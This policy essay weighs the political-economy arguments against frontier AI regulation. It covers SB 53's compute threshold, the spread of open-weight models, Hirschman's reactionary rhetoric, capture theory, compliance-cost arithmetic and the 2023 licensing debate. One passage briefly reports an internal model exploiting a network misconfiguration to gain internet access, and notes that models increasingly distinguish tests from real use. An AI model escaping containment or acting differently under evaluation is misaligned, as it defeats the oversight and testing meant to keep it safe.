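# The case against regulating frontier AI: its political-economy arguments and the challenge of open-weight models

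## Frontier AI regulation and its opponents

Frontier AI regulation means binding rules on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, aimed at severe harms: weapons that could kill large numbers of people, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. These rules bind the developer however customers use the model, unlike rules on particular uses of AI, such as a law against discriminatory hiring software that binds the employer running it. California enacted the first frontier law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. Investors, technology companies, officials and researchers have opposed such laws for reasons that are not all consistent with one another, and the spread of capable models that anyone can download has intensified the dispute.

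### Frontier, closed and open-weight models

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Newer models keep overtaking older ones, so a statute needs a more stable definition. Legislators have mostly chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rules apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California’s SB 53*, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations.

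Computation is a convenient trigger for regulation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. But computation is only a proxy for capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that recent gains come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A count of training operations misses the gains from this longer computation. It can also miss gains from distillation, in which a smaller model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger one.

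The distinction between closed and open-weight models also matters throughout the debate. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through an app or a programming interface, so it can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or fix a fault for everyone at once. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own hardware and modify them. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", but strictly that term also requires the code and information about the training data, under a permissive licence. Meta's Llama models, for example, came with restrictive licences and without their training code.

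Open weights let a hospital keep patient data on its own machines, a small team adapt a model to a language that big companies neglect, and outside researchers look for flaws. But the same access lets users strip out a model's refusals by retraining it on harmful examples, and developers cannot recall weights once copies are circulating. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, though Bengio and colleagues point out that a motivated person will find a copy elsewhere.

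### The harms and the tools

The evidence for the targeted harms is uneven. For biological and chemical weapons, it comes largely from tests. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups have used AI tools in real cyberattacks. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, remains the most disputed of the three harms, but it has precursors. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration that September to gain limited internet access, after which the company paused some of its training. SB 53 is meant to prevent events that kill or seriously injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in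 damage.

Governments can regulate frontier AI in several ways, and much of the argument depends on which one is proposed. The lightest is a transparency duty. Under California's SB 53, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client note *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, secure unreleased weights and govern their own internal use of frontier models. They must also publish reports on each model's capabilities and the results of their risk assessments. Developers must report serious incidents to the state and face civil penalties for violations, but these rules do not require them to pass any test or review before releasing a model.

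Testing and audit requirements go further, because someone other than the developer checks the work. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025), legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Another problem with audits is who pays the auditor. Lorica, a data scientist who writes about the AI industry, notes that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities, and would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation. Tests are also getting harder to trust, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

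Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterward, and the prospect of paying is supposed to encourage care. A court must decide whether the harm came from a fault in the model or a mistake by the company that built a product on it. With an open-weight model, a third party may also have altered the weights before the company used them. Compulsory insurance could spread the cost, but insurers price risks from past losses, and there are hardly any from AI catastrophes.

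Licensing requires developers to get official approval before they train or release a model. A power to block releases is narrower, because developers can release models by default and officials may stop only those that look too dangerous. Some proposals also cover hardware. California's earlier bill, SB 1047 of 2024, would have required operators of computer clusters to be able to shut down the resources used to train an advanced model, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Other proposals, including one of the bills before Congress in late 2026, would temporarily halt development. The more restrictive a proposal is, the more it matters whether officials can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Many strong objections to licensing apply only weakly to a requirement that developers publish a safety framework.

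### Five positions that often run together

Opponents of frontier AI regulation hold at least five separate positions, though they tend to be treated as a single camp. Evidence against one position may not weaken the others.

Some think the risk from AI is overstated. In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords judged that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were far more mundane. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, quotes that judgement and describes how ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 cast doubt on it; within a year the government had set up an institute to monitor the risks. The committee was describing the AI of 2018, so its judgement is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Newer versions of the view rest on different grounds.

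Other opponents can accept that the danger is real and still expect government to handle it badly. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance and the Fallacies*, objects that people who trust the state over company self-regulation recognize the profit motive but overlook the state's inadequacies. This is a fair reason to compare actual companies with actual agencies, but it does not settle which would perform better, and the answer probably varies with the regulatory tool. An agency that cannot hire enough people who understand frontier models would make a poor licensing authority but might still manage to collect incident reports.

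A third view is that governments should regulate uses of AI and leave the models alone. The British government adopted it as policy in 2022, writing that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". The approach appeals because existing regulators already know medicine, finance and transport, and because a model that is harmless in one setting may do damage in another. But it does little about harms that arise before a model is put to use, such as a model escaping from a laboratory's test environment, or about users who do not intend to obey the law. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that Britain needs a regulator for the most advanced AI development as well.

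Opponents also argue that regulation would slow growth or weaken the American lead over China. In July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, arguing that limits would undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese AI, as Chow reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026). The letter concerned only open weights, and a company could sign it and still accept transparency rules for closed models. Several writers deny that the trade-off is as general as such arguments imply. Herbosch (2026), in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, calls the choice between safety and innovation a false one. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend avoiding overregulation for now while building up the government's capacity to act later. They think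 some measures would reduce risk with no meaningful effect on innovation, which may well be true but is much harder to believe of a licensing system that delays every release.

The last position is that the rules would entrench the large companies that already lead the market. Masnick (2026), writing in Techdirt, accused Anthropic of denying that it wanted to ban open-weight models while seeking to ban everything that makes them good, and noted that the company had never released one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observed that the big American laboratories were warning of risk while cheaper Chinese open-weight models eroded their commercial edge. The suspicion is reasonable, and economists have a developed theory of how regulated industries come to shape their own regulation. Still, a commercial motive is a reason to check an argument,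 not evidence that the argument is wrong. Opponents of the rules have commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models. The charge also depends on how a law is drafted, because a $500 million revenue threshold places most of the burden on the leading companies.

One person may hold several of these views. Lorica considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and prefers to govern applications through existing law, sector by sector. Yet he also supports rules on developers, including security requirements for training environments, incident reports on internal models and meaningful access for independent evaluators, so the label "opponent of frontier regulation" fits him only partly. Other views are harder to combine. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has no need to argue that government would manage it badly, and anyone who does argue this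 accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that there is a risk to manage.

### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best-known account of the recurring arguments against reform. His 1988 lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, which grew into a book three years later, examined opposition to the French Revolution, the widening of the vote and the welfare state. He observed that opponents in all three periods usually attacked the means of reform rather than the goal, because public opinion favoured the goal. The futility thesis holds that a reform will change nothing that matters, the perversity thesis that it will produce the opposite of what reformers intend, and the jeopardy thesis that it may work but will endanger an earlier, valued achievement.

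Opponents of frontier AI regulation argue that it is futile to bind a few American companies when anyone can download a Chinese model nearly as capable. They also call regulation perverse, because rules meant to restrain powerful laboratories end up removing their competitors, and rules meant to improve safety push users toward models with weaker safeguards. Finally, they argue that regulation jeopardizes the American lead, economic growth and the open exchange of research.

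These arguments fit Hirschman's scheme imperfectly. The claim that the risk is overstated falls outside it because it is an objection to the goal. The jeopardy argument also differs from the form Hirschman found most persuasive, which set one reform against another so that listeners could compare like with like. He said that weighing quite different costs and benefits was difficult and subjective, and opponents of AI regulation do this when they weigh growth against a small chance of catastrophe. Those who cite China try to avoid the difficulty by treating the American lead as a form of safety, which makes their argument stronger if the premise holds.

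Hirschman also remarked that the futility and perversity arguments are hard to reconcile, since a reform can hardly have both no effect and a disastrous one, and that different critics generally make them. Opponents of frontier AI rules can make both arguments without contradiction if they are clear about what the rules would affect, since the same law might do nothing to reduce the risk but still change the market considerably.

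None of this shows that any of the arguments is false. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but doubted that they are as common as people claim. He noted that compulsory seat belts may make some drivers careless but are unlikely to increase deaths. Side effects usually leave some of the benefit intact. In a later reply in The American Prospect, he added that being able to imagine a perverse reaction is very little evidence that it is likely, though reformers should look out for such reactions. The political theorist John Dunn, reviewing the book in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman* (1991), wrote that the three arguments are easily misapplied but can carry "warnings of the greatest practical urgency". He thought Burke's prediction about the French Revolution had been right in the short term.

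The book examines reformers' stock arguments in the same way. Reformers argue that delay is dangerous, that new benefits and existing ones reinforce each other, and that history is on their side. Supporters of frontier regulation use at least two of these arguments. They warn that a catastrophe may happen before a law is in place, which is an argument about the danger of delay, and they claim that safety and innovation advance together, which resembles the argument about mutual reinforcement. Both claims could also be true.

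One reason Hirschman expected perverse effects to be rare was that governments make policy in repeated small steps and can correct their mistakes. This applies only partly to frontier AI, because no one can reverse the release of a model's weights. A legislature can amend a compute threshold that turns out badly, although Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

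### What open-weight progress does to the argument

The British government's AI Security Institute estimated that by July 2026 the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (cited in Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The two sides of the debate draw opposite conclusions from facts like this one.

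Suppose a law requires every closed developer to stop its models from helping with a certain kind of cyberattack, and the safeguards work perfectly. Some months later an open-weight model reaches the same capability, someone removes its refusals, and anyone with the hardware can carry out the attack. The law has delayed this by about as long as open models lag behind closed ones. If that lag shrinks toward zero, so does the benefit, while the regulated companies still pay to comply. On this reasoning, rules for a handful of firms become pointless, and they may also send customers to developers not bound by American rules.

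The same events also make doing nothing harder to defend as open models improve. Without any law, dangerous capabilities would still spread to everyone, with no lasting safeguard and no means of recall. Opponents of regulation could no longer argue that companies can police their own services, because there would be no service left to police. It also does little to help their case to argue that each new release adds little to what is already available. Researchers call this addition marginal risk, and Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of small additions can add up to a large one.

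These two lines of reasoning conflict less than they seem to. The first concerns whether rules on a few closed developers still work, and the second concerns whether the problem is serious enough to need some policy response. Someone could accept both and favour conditions on the release of weights, better American open models, or defences further downstream, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a position of this kind on trade law, arguing that developers lose control of weights once they publish them but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

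Whether open-weight models undermine regulation also depends on the harm. An attacker can use the most capable model that will comply, so open-weight progress directly weakens any protection that relies on closed companies' safeguards. The risk of losing control of AI depends more on the leading laboratories, which have the most capable systems, often before any release. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that open models lack the ability, and their users the computing power, to begin a process of AI improving itself, and that the laboratories' internal systems are far ahead and probably pulling further away. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, and the conclusion suits such a company. The argument holds regardless, because open models can be close behind the best public models and still far behind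 internal ones. Foreign access to open models therefore does not make a US rule about internal testing pointless.

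## Before 2023: the economics of regulation

The argument that AI rules would entrench the leading companies draws on economic research that began decades before frontier models existed. Economists studying oil refiners, truckers and airlines asked why governments so often adopted rules that raised prices and kept new firms out.

### Why an industry might want regulation

The best-known answer came from George Stigler of the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated rules that plainly hurt the industry they cover, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions that the same theory could explain.

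Stigler began by asking why an industry with enough power to win favors from government asks for rules instead of money. American quotas on imported oil cost the public $5 billion or more a year, and refiners would have been just as happy with half of that in cash. He argued that new refiners would have entered the industry to claim a share of any cash subsidy. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over the entry of new firms. Such an industry might also ask the government to hold back substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine, or to fix prices.

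Voters put up with this partly because the losses are spread so thinly. Divided among roughly 200 million Americans, $5 billion a year comes to $25 each, which is too little to make most people study oil policy, let alone campaign about it. Anyone who did campaign would share the gains with everyone who didn't. A refiner with millions of dollars at stake has much more reason to act. As an essay in ProMarket (2021) explains, Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the conclusion that a compact group of producers will organize more successfully than scattered consumers. Economists call this pattern concentrated benefits and diffuse costs.

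Frontier AI regulation partly reverses the pattern. A rule that lowers the chance of a catastrophe benefits everyone a little, while its direct costs fall on a few rich and well-organized developers. By Olson's logic, we would expect those developers to defeat the rule or weaken it. Anyone who claims that they want it must also show that some of them would gain more from their rivals' difficulties than they would spend on compliance.

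Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In one test, he tried to explain why some American states allowed heavier trucks than others in the early 1930s. He predicted looser limits where many farmers owned trucks, where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were good. All three predictions held for four-wheel trucks, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states. But the third fits the public-interest view of regulation equally well, since heavy trucks damage poor roads. In a second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, only nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust.

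He also did not think that regulation always favors the largest firms. When the government allotted oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, while the largest received 3.8 percent. He reasoned that small firms have more influence in politics than in an unregulated market.

Stigler wrote little about people who support a rule on principle. The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave them a larger part in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He recalled reviewing proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s, when he had hoped to teach the regulators some economics. Many of them already knew it, and some companies were afraid that he would get rid of costly rules that applied to them. To explain why companies might want such rules, he gave the example of laws that close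 bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Regulators like them too because they are easy to administer.

Critics of frontier AI regulation cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and the large laboratories as the bootleggers. The comparison doesn't settle whether the campaigners are right about the risks of AI. It is most useful as a reason to read a bill's details, because a bootlegger's influence should show up in who has to comply and who does not. For example, Baptists would welcome a Sunday closing law that also paid for raids on bootleggers, but bootleggers would not. Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of coalition, made up of companies that sell chips or services and people who sincerely believe in open research.

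### Raising rivals' costs

A company that supports regulation usually has to pay for its own compliance, but it can still profit if the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive others out and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can increase its profits immediately, even if no rival leaves, because rivals with higher costs produce less. A mandatory product standard, for instance, may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

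Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small firms, each of which keeps producing until the cost of one more unit equals that price. When this marginal cost rises for the fringe, the small firms supply less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Put in terms of market shares and elasticities, the condition is:

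ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εs)] > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost, ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. ε measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and εs measures how strongly the fringe's output responds to the price. Suppose the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, ε is 1 and εs is 2.5. The expression in square brackets then equals 2, so a rule that adds $10 a unit to the fringe's marginal cost raises the price by $5. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $5 to its own average cost.

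The strategy works badly when buyers have alternatives. If customers can download an equally good model from a developer outside the law's reach, a burden on domestic rivals will not let the leading company charge much more. The argument that American rules would let the big laboratories dominate the market is therefore in tension with the argument that those rules would drive customers to Chinese open-weight models. Both could happen in different parts of the market, but each effect limits the other.

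The condition also depends on marginal costs, but many compliance costs do not vary with output. A developer writes one safety framework whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost gives a small firm that stays in business no reason to raise its price or produce less. The harm comes from some small firms leaving the market and others never entering it.

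### The arithmetic of a fixed compliance cost

If complying with a rule costs every firm the same amount each year, that cost takes a smaller share of revenue from larger firms. A fixed cost of $5 million a year is 10 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 million, but 0.01 percent for a company with revenue of $50 billion. If the smaller company's profit before this cost is less than 10 percent of revenue, the rule eliminates it. Costs that grow in proportion to revenue take the same percentage from both companies, so the smaller company's disadvantage comes entirely from the fixed cost.

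Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a blog post about the economist Sam Peltzman's views, gives examples of the same concern from drug and banking regulation. Established firms are far better able than small innovators to bear the cost of proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, meant to make American banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman argued that a rule can do good on balance and still reduce competition.

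A legislature can remove the burden on small firms by exempting those below a certain size. With a threshold of $500 million in revenue, as in the main duties of California's SB 53, the figures change as follows.

| Annual revenue | Burden with no exemption | Burden with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0 |
| $499 million | 1% | 0 |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
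| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The exemption caps the worst burden at F divided by the threshold, which is 1 percent here and would be 5 percent at a threshold of $100 million. But a firm that grows from $499 million to $500 million in revenue suddenly owes $5 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $25 million in revenue to make that up. Some firms will stay just below the threshold or rearrange their business to get under it. Lawmakers can soften the jump by phasing the duties in.

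A startup with no sales yet, or a research group that gives its weights away, may train a very large model with almost no revenue, so it makes more sense to compare F with its budget than with its revenue. For a company that already has to spend $500 million on training, another $5 million raises the cost of entry by 1 percent, which is unlikely to decide whether it enters. Delay can matter much more. A startup that spends $10 million a month and cannot sell anything until officials approve its model loses $60 million over a six-month review. The fixed-cost argument is therefore strongest against licensing without an exemption and weakest against a reporting duty that applies only to large companies.

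### Airlines and control over entry

The US Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) is the textbook case of a regulator that protected the firms it regulated. From 1938 it decided which airlines could fly the major interstate ("trunk") routes and controlled their fares. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, the board never certified a new domestic airline for trunk service, although 79 had applied since 1950 and the market had grown more than 240-fold since 1938. Still, 86 new airlines of other kinds started up. But by 1978, mergers and failures had reduced the original 16 trunk airlines to ten, which held 90 percent of the market, according to a FindLaw article.

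Regulation raised airline fares by as much as 50 to 100 percent, according to Jordan's *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (1975). Two years later, *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated that travelers could have saved over a billion dollars a year between 1969 and 1974 if the regulated airlines had operated more like those under less regulation. That estimate depends on how comparable the two groups of airlines were, but the record on entry does not.

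Opponents of AI licensing can fairly cite the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), because an agency that may refuse entry can end up refusing everyone. The comparison is much weaker for other kinds of AI rules. A duty to publish test results gives officials no power to keep a company out, and even a licensing agency need not control prices or decide whether the market has room for another firm. Aviation also had separate safety rules, which stayed in place when Congress dismantled the CAB's economic controls.

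Airline deregulation is a problem for the strongest version of capture theory. In the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, the U.S. Congress made encouraging new airlines an explicit goal. Yandle attributed the change to rising energy prices, population shifts, new aircraft and the publicity given to research on regulation. An industry's hold on its regulator can therefore weaken, although in this case it took 40 years.

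### Apps and websites after the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is closer to the fixed-cost argument because it required no license. It applied to firms of every size that handled EU residents' personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the arrival of new apps then fell by 47.2 percent.

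The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3 percent of usage, and the loss of new apps probably mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as steeply as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that developers could not tell beforehand which apps would succeed. If so, a rule that discourages half of all attempts would also prevent nearly half of the successes. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run users would lose about a third of the value they got from apps. They also found some of the intended benefit, as the share of new apps that asked for privacy-sensitive permissions fell from roughly 50 percent to 44 percent.

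The study's weak point is its lack of a comparison group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of apps made by EU developers vanished, but the rate was between 37.7 and 50 percent in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Either the law had effects worldwide or something else was removing apps. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argued that the study had overlooked Google's removal of outdated and low-quality apps from its store, which began at about the same time, and had probably overestimated the exits. The total number of apps in Apple's store did not drop comparably.

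This objection is serious for the exit figure but weaker for the entry figure, because Janßen and colleagues found that new apps fell by about half in Apple's store too. They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR very likely deterred some developers, though it is hard to say how many.

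For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) visited more than 27,000 leading websites throughout 2018, posing as a user in France, and recorded which companies supplied each site with services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers. Concentration in the supplier market had risen by 17 percent, because sites were more likely to keep the big suppliers, above all Google and Facebook. By the end of the year both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall, but the advertising market was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. It is unclear how reassuring this recovery is, because regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020 and sites may simply have stopped worrying about enforcement.

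The main mechanism here was websites' choice of suppliers, not compliance costs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have favored large suppliers because they offered a better product or posed less legal risk. Something similar could happen in AI, even under a law that exempts small developers, if banks and hospitals come to prefer models from companies that publish the required safety reports. The app study applies less well to frontier AI, because the GDPR covered even people who write apps alone, whereas a frontier rule with a high threshold covers a few companies that already spend vast sums. The study would be more relevant to a rule that also covered the many small teams that adapt other people's models.

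### Permission as the default

If nobody can predict which innovations will succeed, there is a case for letting people try them without asking permission. Adam Thierer, then a policy analyst at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, made this case in the 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. The law, Thierer argued, should allow new technologies and business models by default and deal with harms as they appear, through lawsuits, consumer protection law and social adaptation. Anyone who wants to stop an innovation should have to show that it would do serious harm. *Permissionless Innovation* opposed the precautionary principle in the form that requires innovators to prove a product is safe before they proceed. On this view, a society that plans around worst cases loses many of the benefits of innovation without learning what they would have been.

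Thierer was also wary of regulatory capture. Kiesling's *What is Regulatory Capture?* quotes his 2010 definition, in which special interests co-opt policymakers to further their own ends. The two concerns are related, because requiring permission creates an official whom established companies have good reason to influence.

The argument relies on being able to correct mistakes. Wrongly refusing a good product deprives people of what they would have gained from it in the meantime, and wrongly allowing a bad one exposes them to harm until someone stops it. For most apps, that harm is small and temporary. Thierer accepted precaution where a harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so part of the dispute over frontier AI is whether it falls under that exception.

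Suppose a review delays a product worth $1 billion a year by six months, at a cost of $500 million. If the review has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a $1 trillion disaster, its expected benefit is $1 billion, which justifies the delay. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected benefit falls to $100 million, less than the delay costs. Nobody can measure such probabilities well enough to know whether the review is worthwhile, which helps explain why people who agree on the logic still disagree about the policy.

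### What counts as capture

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in Stigler's article. Capture later became a common explanation for almost any regulatory failure. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Harvard Business School professor David Moss complained that people who used the phrase rarely offered much evidence. Their definition, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, covers regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

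Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that the rule departs from it, and show that the industry caused the departure. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that the laws Congress has passed can serve as a guide to the public interest. Showing that big firms did well is not enough. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust after paying to meet it. He presumed that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any federal policy, or broad public support could equally explain the firms' silence.

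Some well-known cases have not held up under closer study. Historians long blamed established radio stations for the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to expand the broadcast band in 1927. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that there is essentially no evidence for this, and that listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision.

Requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases, because companies seldom write down that they want a rule in order to hurt competitors. It is the right standard for an accusation, but a legislature drafting a bill has less need of it. A fixed cost weighs more heavily on small firms whether or not anyone planned it that way, so a bill can be badly designed even without capture.

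Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. In the simplest version of their formula, capture is weak if a rule's benefits still exceed its costs plus the loss that industry influence causes, and strong if they fall short. A rule with benefits of $100 million and costs of $40 million can lose up to $60 million to industry influence before the public would be better off without it. They suspect that strong capture is rare. Where capture is weak, repealing the rule loses a net benefit, so they recommend other remedies, such as independent experts, officials whose job is to argue the other side, and programs that give consumers a voice within the agency. Expertise is a particular difficulty in complex fields such as frontier AI, where regulators may depend on companies for information and appear captured even when they are pursuing the public interest.

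Industry can also use its influence to weaken or prevent a rule, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think this is probably far more common today than the kind Stigler described, because modern health, safety and environmental rules mostly impose costs companies want to avoid. Opponents of AI regulation seldom mention corrosive capture. When California legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 to satisfy the bill's critics, the change may have been corrosive capture or a sensible correction. To call it capture, one would have to show that the audits were worth their cost to the public and that industry pressure removed them.

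## 2023: licensing and the charge of regulatory capture

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, less than six months after the company released ChatGPT. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a license, as a nuclear power plant does, and Altman replied that the company had been calling for this. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he also agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take a license away. The law firm Pillsbury lists Graham, a Republican, and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who backed a new federal agency for AI. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman told lawmakers he did not want to slow down small startups or open-source projects, though they would still have to "comply with things".

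Of the other two witnesses, one wanted less regulation than Altman and the other wanted more. Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency and wanted rules on particular uses of AI, with licenses for at most some tools. Gary Marcus, an academic and critic of the big AI companies, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new drugs, and an agency that could recall a product after release.

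### The licensing proposal

In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out a much fuller version of the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons why frontier models need rules of their own: dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly in training, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and models spread quickly. Meta had intended its first Llama model only for approved researchers, but within a week of the announcement people had posted the weights on several websites.

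Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to start by setting safety standards, with help from companies, academics and civil society, and by requiring developers to register and report their work. Developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide how to release it. A model with no severe risks would face no extra restrictions. If some uses looked dangerous, the developer might have to verify customers' identities or limit fine-tuning. If no safeguard was good enough, the developer should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

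A government could begin enforcing the standards with voluntary certification and then create an authority with the power to fine. It could also require a license to release a frontier model widely. Perhaps it could require another to train one, because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers use their models internally. Anderljung and colleagues thought licenses were "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and might overburden developers if applied to the models of 2023.

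President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required reports, not licenses, from companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested as an example. The companies had to tell the government about their plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Critics objected, according to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, that the order set an arbitrary limit on the development of the next generation of models. But a company could cross the threshold as long as it filed the reports, so the objection fits a licensing system better than the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

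### Accusations about motive

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had already attacked the push for regulation in June, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the firm's website. He called sincere safety campaigners Baptists and the executives who would profit from less competition bootleggers, and predicted that the bootleggers would win. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a precedent. Reformers had wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, he wrote, but those banks had since grown much larger.

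That is weak evidence about the law, because the banks might have grown just as much without it. Andreessen also did not name the AI companies he had in mind. On a podcast that summer, he said big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" open only to firms that could afford many lawyers and former officials. His firm declined to give Fortune (2023) any examples.

He also counted anyone paid to spread alarm about AI, by salary or grant, as a probable bootlegger. But Yandle's bootleggers profit from the law itself, and a university researcher gains nothing comparable when a startup fails to get a license. Venture capitalists who invest in AI startups have a financial interest too. a16z later repeated the charge against advocacy groups while explaining why it had built its own political program.

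Andreessen accepted that the Baptists could give the bootleggers cover even if they were right about the danger, so he argued separately that the danger was imaginary. He called the idea that AI might decide to kill people a category error, since software is not alive and has no goals, and he asked what evidence could prove the worriers wrong. That is a fair question about predictions of doom, but it is a weaker objection to the tests that Anderljung and colleagues wanted, such as checking whether a model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

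Two AI researchers made similar accusations that October. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying heavily to attempt regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source models and were stoking fears of human extinction. He thought licensing was a terrible idea even if the people proposing it meant well. Two years later, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made the same charge against Anthropic.

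The suspicion had some basis. OpenAI had published few technical details of GPT-4, its newest model, and Fortune quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding them. But Meta, LeCun's employer, was giving away its own models and would have suffered under a rule that discouraged this.

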